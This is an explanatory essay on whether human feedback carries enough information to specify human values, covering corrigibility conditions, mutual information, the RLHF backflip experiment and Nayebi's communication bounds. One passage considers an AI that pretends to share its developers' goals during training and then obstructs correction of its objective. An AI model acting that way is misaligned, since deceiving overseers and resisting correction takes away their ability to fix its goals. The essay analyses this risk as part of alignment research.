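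Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which correction works. In their interactive version, people can replace the robot's objective or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This isn't enough by itself because, in the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of something people value for a minute gain in something its objective counts, and the best response is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an attribute its objective leaves out only to gain as much as possible of those it counts.

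At each interval, people tell the robot to improve the attributes that currently matter most to them, relative to the resources those attributes require. As long as the world hasn't changed much, any improvement by the robot's measure is a real improvement. When people's priorities shift, they send a new objective. This works until the attributes left out matter as much as those included. It also requires that the robot change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that it not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

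No single objective in this scheme comes close to matching human values as a whole. If the robot already has concepts for 100 attributes, naming the ten that matter most takes about 44 bits, plus the bits needed to specify how to score them. People may send many such messages, so the total isn't necessarily small. But they only have to judge situations that arise, whereas the designer in Marklund and colleagues' example has to list fallbacks in advance for millions of futures that never happen.

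A looser match is enough only for the part of the specification that people can still correct. The Outcome Pump's regret button didn't help, because the user died before pressing it. People can later correct an AI that is slightly wrong about jam, but an AI that is slightly wrong about whether to let people change its objective may never let them correct it. Another participant in the 2019 discussion worried about an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training. Training would no longer keep such an AI's real goals close to the intended ones, so they could be completely rather than slightly wrong, and the AI would have a reason to obstruct correction. Specifying that an AI should accept correction might take far fewer bits than specifying human values, because it leaves people to supply most of the content, but nobody in these debates has counted the bits.

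## Information in feedback and description length of the target

Developers can't reliably tell whether feedback could supply a good enough specification of human values by comparing the number of bits in each. This is true even if they know exactly how many bits the specification takes, in an agreed language and with an agreed time limit. A few bits of feedback can be enough for a very long specification, and a huge amount can be too little for a short one.

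### What a set of labels can reveal

Let T be the target, which the learner doesn't know, and F the labels it will receive. The mutual information between them is the entropy of the labels minus whatever part of it has nothing to do with the target:

I(F; T) = H(F) − H(F|T).

Here H(F|T) is the uncertainty about the labels that would remain even if the learner knew the target, because people make mistakes, get bored or misread the question. It can't be negative, so the labels can't carry more information about the target than their entropy. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Grünwald and Vitányi point out, so it can't exceed H(T), the learner's initial uncertainty about the target.

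The target's description length appears in neither limit. Grünwald and Vitányi give a simple example of how much entropy and Kolmogorov complexity can differ. A source that always sends one of two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, but each message can have any Kolmogorov complexity. If the messages are two long novels, one bit is enough to identify which novel was sent, provided the receiver already has both.

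### Twenty answers and a million-bit target

Suppose a learner has a list of 2^20 (about a million) equally likely candidates for human values, each a million-bit program that can't be shortened. If each yes-or-no question splits the remaining candidates in half, 20 correct answers identify the right one, so the learner has a million-bit specification after 20 bits of feedback.

Nearly all of those million bits were already in the list, which would fill about 131 gigabytes written out in full. A decoder without the list would still need almost a million more bits after receiving the same 20 answers.

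If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, it carries at most 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the target. Getting 20 bits therefore takes at least 38 labels (20/0.531, rounded up). Those 38 labels have an entropy of nearly 38 bits, but almost half of that comes from the labeller's errors.

Thirty-eight labels is a minimum, and simple methods need more. A learner that asks each of the 20 questions five times and takes the majority answer uses 100 labels and gets all 20 right about 84% of the time. That figure assumes the errors are independent, but someone who misunderstands a question will probably give the same wrong answer all five times.

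### A million labels that add nothing

Suppose torturing a stranger for fun is wrong under every candidate on the list. A million labels on that question can't help the learner choose between the candidates. If the labeller makes no mistakes, the learner can predict every label, so the labels have zero entropy. If the labeller is wrong 10% of the time, the labels have an entropy of about 469,000 bits, but the mutual information between the labels and the target is still zero.

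Repeating a question also soon stops helping, even if the learner did not know the answer at the start. If the only thing to learn is which of two answers is right, a million labels on that question supply at most one bit in total.

A target with a short description can also need a lot of feedback. Take the rule "approve a request if it contains an even number of words". A programmer could write it in perhaps 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. But adding one word to any request reverses the verdict, so a learner whose prior favours similar verdicts for similar requests will give this rule a very low probability. Suppose that prior probability is 2^−10,000 and the learner's model assumes a 5% label error rate. A single label can then multiply the odds in favour of the rule by at most 0.95/0.05, or 19. Reaching even odds takes at least 2,355 labels, and far more if the alternatives with the highest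 prior probability agree with the rule on most requests. If the rule's prior probability is exactly zero, no number of labels is enough.

### When the two numbers can be compared

A prior that gives a target t the probability P(t) corresponds to a code in which t takes L(t) = log₂(1/P(t)) bits. In that code, and in general only in that code, feedback reduces the target's length by exactly the information it supplies. By Bayes' rule, the probability of t after feedback F is P(t) × P(F|t)/P(F). Taking logarithms gives

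length of t after feedback = L(t) − log₂(P(F|t)/P(F)).

The mutual information is the average of the last term over all targets and all feedback the learner considers possible. When the learner gives the right target a probability of at least one half, the remaining length is at most one bit. Feedback must therefore supply at least L(t) − 1 bits before the learner considers the right target more likely than not.

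In the list example, L(t) is 20 bits for every candidate, although each one's program is a million bits long. For the rule about even numbers of words, L(t) is 10,000 bits, although the program is 1,600 bits long. The argument that feedback carries too little information is legitimate if it uses the learner's own L(t). A length measured in any other code can be far too large or far too small.

The last term in the equation can exceed one bit for a single yes-or-no label. If the learner is 99.9% sure that people will approve of something and they don't, it had given that answer a probability of one in a thousand, so the answer can supply about 10 bits. Ord's limit of one bit per attempt applies to the average, so a badly mistaken learner can gain more than one bit per label from a few well-chosen examples that surprise it.

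For the average case, Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, connects the information in feedback to the learner's chance of error. Let there be M candidates, let e be the probability that the learner's guess is wrong after seeing the feedback, and let h(e) be the entropy of an event with that probability. Then

H(T|F) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(M − 1).

This follows from counting the bits needed to correct the learner's guess. Reporting whether it was right takes h(e) bits on average. If it was wrong, naming the right candidate among the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. The correction removes all the remaining uncertainty, so that uncertainty can't have been larger than the correction's average length in bits.

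With M equally likely candidates and a probability e that the learner picks the wrong one, feedback must therefore supply at least log₂ M − h(e) − e × log₂(M − 1) bits. For the list of 2^20 candidates and an error rate of 1%, this is 19.7 bits, which again requires 38 labels if each is right 90% of the time. Accepting a 10% error rate reduces the minimum to 34 labels. After only 20 labels, the learner will pick the wrong candidate at least 42% of the time, however it chooses its questions. Cao's bound on alignment error has the same form. Making every candidate program a thousand times longer would not change these numbers, because the bound depends on the candidates' probabilities and not on their lengths.

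These probabilities have to be the learner's, even if better ones exist. Suppose human values come from a set of 2^20 possibilities, but the learner has never seen the set and considers all million-bit programs equally likely. An expert who knows the set could identify a person's values with 20 bits, while this learner would need a million. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that, in general, a code built on the wrong probabilities can be much longer on average than the best one.

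Comparing Kolmogorov complexity with the size of a feedback file would be justified for a learner that starts with nothing except the reference language. Grünwald and Vitányi define the information that one object y contains about another, x, as the number of bits by which the shortest program for y shortens the description of x. This can't exceed the complexity of y by more than a small constant, so a 900-bit file of labels could save such a learner only about 900 bits of a million-bit specification. A pretrained language model starts with far more than the reference language, so this calculation gives no reason to think that the labels are too few for it.

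### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a small amount of human feedback to train a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip from each pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and the robot practised whatever the network scored highly. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat.

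People often call this 900 bits. For example, *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes the robot as learning from "around 900 individual bits of feedback". The original paper counts queries, and each answer could in principle have had an entropy of up to two bits, because the person could also declare a tie or click "can't tell". If the person used only two of the four answers, the limit is 900 bits in total. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong. If that was accurate, the comparisons gave at most about 640 bits of information about what the person wanted.

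The resulting reward function was much larger. It was an average of several networks, each with two layers of 64 units. In each network, the connections between the two layers alone take 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 32 bits each. The feedback can't have determined all of those bits. The rest came from the random starting values and the training method, which favours small weights. A backflip can also be described in fewer than 131,000 bits. According to a passage quoted in the *Compendium*, the researchers wrote a working reward function by hand in two hours, though its flips were less elegant.

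To keep information about the goal out of the simulator, Christiano and colleagues removed the rule that normally ends an episode when the robot falls over, since it hints that falling is bad. The simulator still supplied the physics, and the robot learned how to move its joints by practising, which required no additional human feedback. The comparisons therefore had to specify only a reward function for what counts as a good backflip, not the policy that performs one.

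People's choices were the robot's only guide to the goal, so specifying a good enough backflip probably took no more than several hundred bits in the code that matched this learner's prior. This estimate applies to one learner and a loose tolerance. It also concerns a behaviour that a person can judge in a second and a half, and most of what people care about cannot be judged that quickly.

Other results in the paper show that the number of labels is a poor guide to what they teach:

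- The system chose pairs of clips on which its networks disagreed most, to avoid asking questions it could already answer. Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it made the results worse.
- Longer clips taught the system more per comparison than single frames did, although an answer has the same maximum entropy in both cases.
- In the video game Qbert, 5,500 human comparisons weren't enough for the system to get past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge.
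- When they collected all the feedback for the game Pong at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played the same endless rally. The early clips showed an untrained player, so the labels covered few of the situations that came up later.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) reports a harder version of the backflip experiment. The Hopper robot learned, using 300 comparisons, to do two flips in each jump. Christiano and colleagues used three times as many comparisons for single flips. The reward function in this method can use earlier moments in a clip, which it needs to count rotations. With a reward function that scored each moment separately, the robot failed to learn the double flip. Such a function cannot represent "two flips" with any weights, so the learner in effect gave that target a prior probability of zero.

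### Are bits scarce?

A commenter on the talk disputed Wentworth's claim that the central challenge of alignment is getting enough bits about human values. The commenter argued that such bits are everywhere, because pointing a camera at almost anything in the world today, or reading almost anything on the internet, provides information about what people value. In their view, the hard part is that nobody knows how to use this information to give an AI one set of goals and not another.

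Wentworth replied that these are the same problem. If we can't use some data to narrow down the possible AIs, we don't have any information about the thing the data is supposedly about.

The commenter objected that this makes "information" mean "what we know how to do". A channel's capacity limits how many different messages it can carry, but doesn't guarantee success at any task. If two people share no language, a better telephone line won't help them understand each other. The commenter also thought that finding human values in a space of possible values would achieve little, because nobody knows how to make any particular point in that space an AI's goal.

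Wentworth then restated the claim as a problem of making symbols inside a machine refer reliably to particular things in the world. Shannon's formula measures an amount of information but doesn't define what the information is about, and Wentworth argued that getting bits that are really "about" human values is harder than getting enough bits.

Part of the dispute is about words. The commenter meant channel capacity, which depends only on the channel. Wentworth's bits are closer to mutual information, which depends on what the learner believes about how the data relate to the target. Someone who doesn't know the speaker's language has little idea which sounds express which wishes, so for them a long call can have high entropy but almost no mutual information with what the speaker wants. A learner that has worked out the language gets far more from the same call. Both could therefore agree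 that raw data is plentiful but usable information about values may be scarce.

The commenter's last point still holds in these terms. Even if the 20 answers identify the right candidate out of a million, the developers still have to make an AI pursue it and not merely know it. Wentworth can count this step in bits too, because the developers still have to exclude the possible AIs that know people's values and ignore them. But the search is then over AIs and their goals, so the developers need bits about what goes on inside an AI as well as bits about people. More labels of people's preferences won't necessarily provide the bits about the AI. Demski's example, in which raters' approval coincides with what they want in every case they see, has the same structure.

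The commenter also asked in what sense developers would need bits about human values if they could state the effect they want in natural abstractions. These are concepts that many different minds would arrive at because of the world's structure. Wentworth agreed that developers wouldn't need such bits, and considered this one of the attractions of the idea. For example, it might be possible to state an instruction to build a bridge between two towns in these concepts. The instruction would then be short for any learner that had picked up the relevant concepts from the world, even if it had never studied people's preferences.

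### How many bits it takes to agree

Some of the strongest formal claims about the information that alignment requires come from a different branch of mathematics, communication complexity, which studies how many bits people or machines have to exchange to complete a task together. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a task of this kind. The set-up has four parameters:

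- M is the number of objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective is a function that gives every possible state of some task a score between 0 and 1.
- N is the number of agents, counting both people and AIs.
- ε is how far apart two agents' expected scores may be while still counting as agreement.
- δ is the acceptable probability that they are further apart than that.

The agents start with different private knowledge and send one another messages. They agree when, for each objective and each pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi compares the messages to the feedback used in present-day training: ratings, safety flags and choices between two answers.

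Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents have to exchange at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With 100 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the expression comes to about 66,000 when the logarithm is in base 2. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it, because every pair has to agree. Developers may care only whether each AI agrees with people, and not whether the AIs agree with one another, in which case the cost of adding more AIs could grow more slowly.

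A small example shows where the logarithm comes from. Ann and Ben each have a private number, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the score is the average of the two. If each tells the other which of 50 equal intervals their number lies in, which takes six bits each, their expected scores will differ by at most 0.01. To keep the difference within 0.0001, they need 5,000 intervals, which takes 13 bits each.

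In this example, Ann and Ben both know the objective from the start, and "the average of the two numbers" describes it completely. The bits they exchange are about their private numbers. With a million pairs of private numbers and a million such averages, they would have to exchange millions of bits, although a one-line program would still describe every objective. Conversely, two agents with identical beliefs, identical evidence and the same billion-bit objective already agree, so they don't need to exchange anything.

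Nayebi's bounds therefore measure the communication needed for agreement and don't set a lower limit on the length of a description of human values. The agents also count as agreeing even if their expected scores are all wrong in the same way.

The general bound shows that agreement requires this much communication for some objectives and beliefs, so typical ones may require less. The bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable therefore depends on M being enormous, as it would be if every state of the world needed its own objective. If human values amounted to a hundred or a thousand objectives, this bound would be no obstacle. Anyone applying the theorem has to supply M, and people could divide the same values into ten broad objectives or ten thousand narrow ones.

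Nayebi gets larger bounds by restricting how the agents communicate. One of them adds a term for how much their initial beliefs differ, and multiplies it by D, the number of states in the smallest task:

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)).

Here ν is a distance between the agents' priors, which is zero if they share one. For a task with a million states and ν = 0.1, D × ν is 100,000, while the logarithm is less than 7 at a tolerance of 0.01. This bound applies if each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor, much as each label in the earlier example could change the odds by a factor of at most 19. The agents also have to build a common prior by a particular method before they try to agree on the scores.

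Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible and gives an upper limit on the number of messages it takes. In the basic version, each message is an exact real number, which could contain infinitely many bits, so the upper limit is in messages, whereas the lower limits are in bits. A second version has the same upper limit but uses only the messages "high", "medium" and "low", which take two bits each.

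Another result concerns how many samples agents with limited computing power need. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a very rare event, a method that relies on random sampling has to draw enough samples to come across it, about a million if the event's probability is one in a million. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety. That advice would make sense even if human values had a very short description.

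### Does pretraining avoid the bound?

In an online discussion of these results, one commenter suggested that needing many bits matters less if most alignment happens in pretraining. Human values might be large, complex and fragile, but a model given the right pointer could still deduce nearly all of them from its training text. Developers would then need to supply only the pointer after pretraining.

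Someone defending the bound replied that pretraining doesn't avoid it. A pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and building that space so that the index works requires "resolving the same M-way ambiguity" during pretraining. The bound therefore applies at whichever stage of training supplies the bits. The commenter agreed but said that some bits are much easier to get than others. Thirty trillion tokens of text come to roughly 10^15 bits, more than the network can store.

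The reply seems to conflate two uses of M. In Nayebi's theorem, M is the number of objectives on which the agents have to agree, and the number of bits needed is proportional to M. An "M-way ambiguity" would normally mean uncertainty among M candidates, as in Cao's bound, which takes only log₂ M bits to resolve. When M is a million, the first use implies millions of bits and the second about 20.

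The commenter is right that the source of the bits matters. Pretraining on human text probably brings a model's expectations closer to people's, which would reduce ν and therefore the term that contains D. It wouldn't necessarily remove the rest of the bound. According to the earlier version of Nayebi's paper, the agents in the worst case behind the general bound already share a prior, as Ann and Ben do. Ann and Ben still have to exchange their private numbers. Similarly, an AI that has read everything ever published may still have to ask a particular person what they want.

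The defender is right about the total, since a model can't contain information it never received from anywhere. But the argument that feedback carries too little information concerns only the bits the model still lacks when feedback begins. That number could be 20 or 20 billion, and neither participant had measured it for any model.
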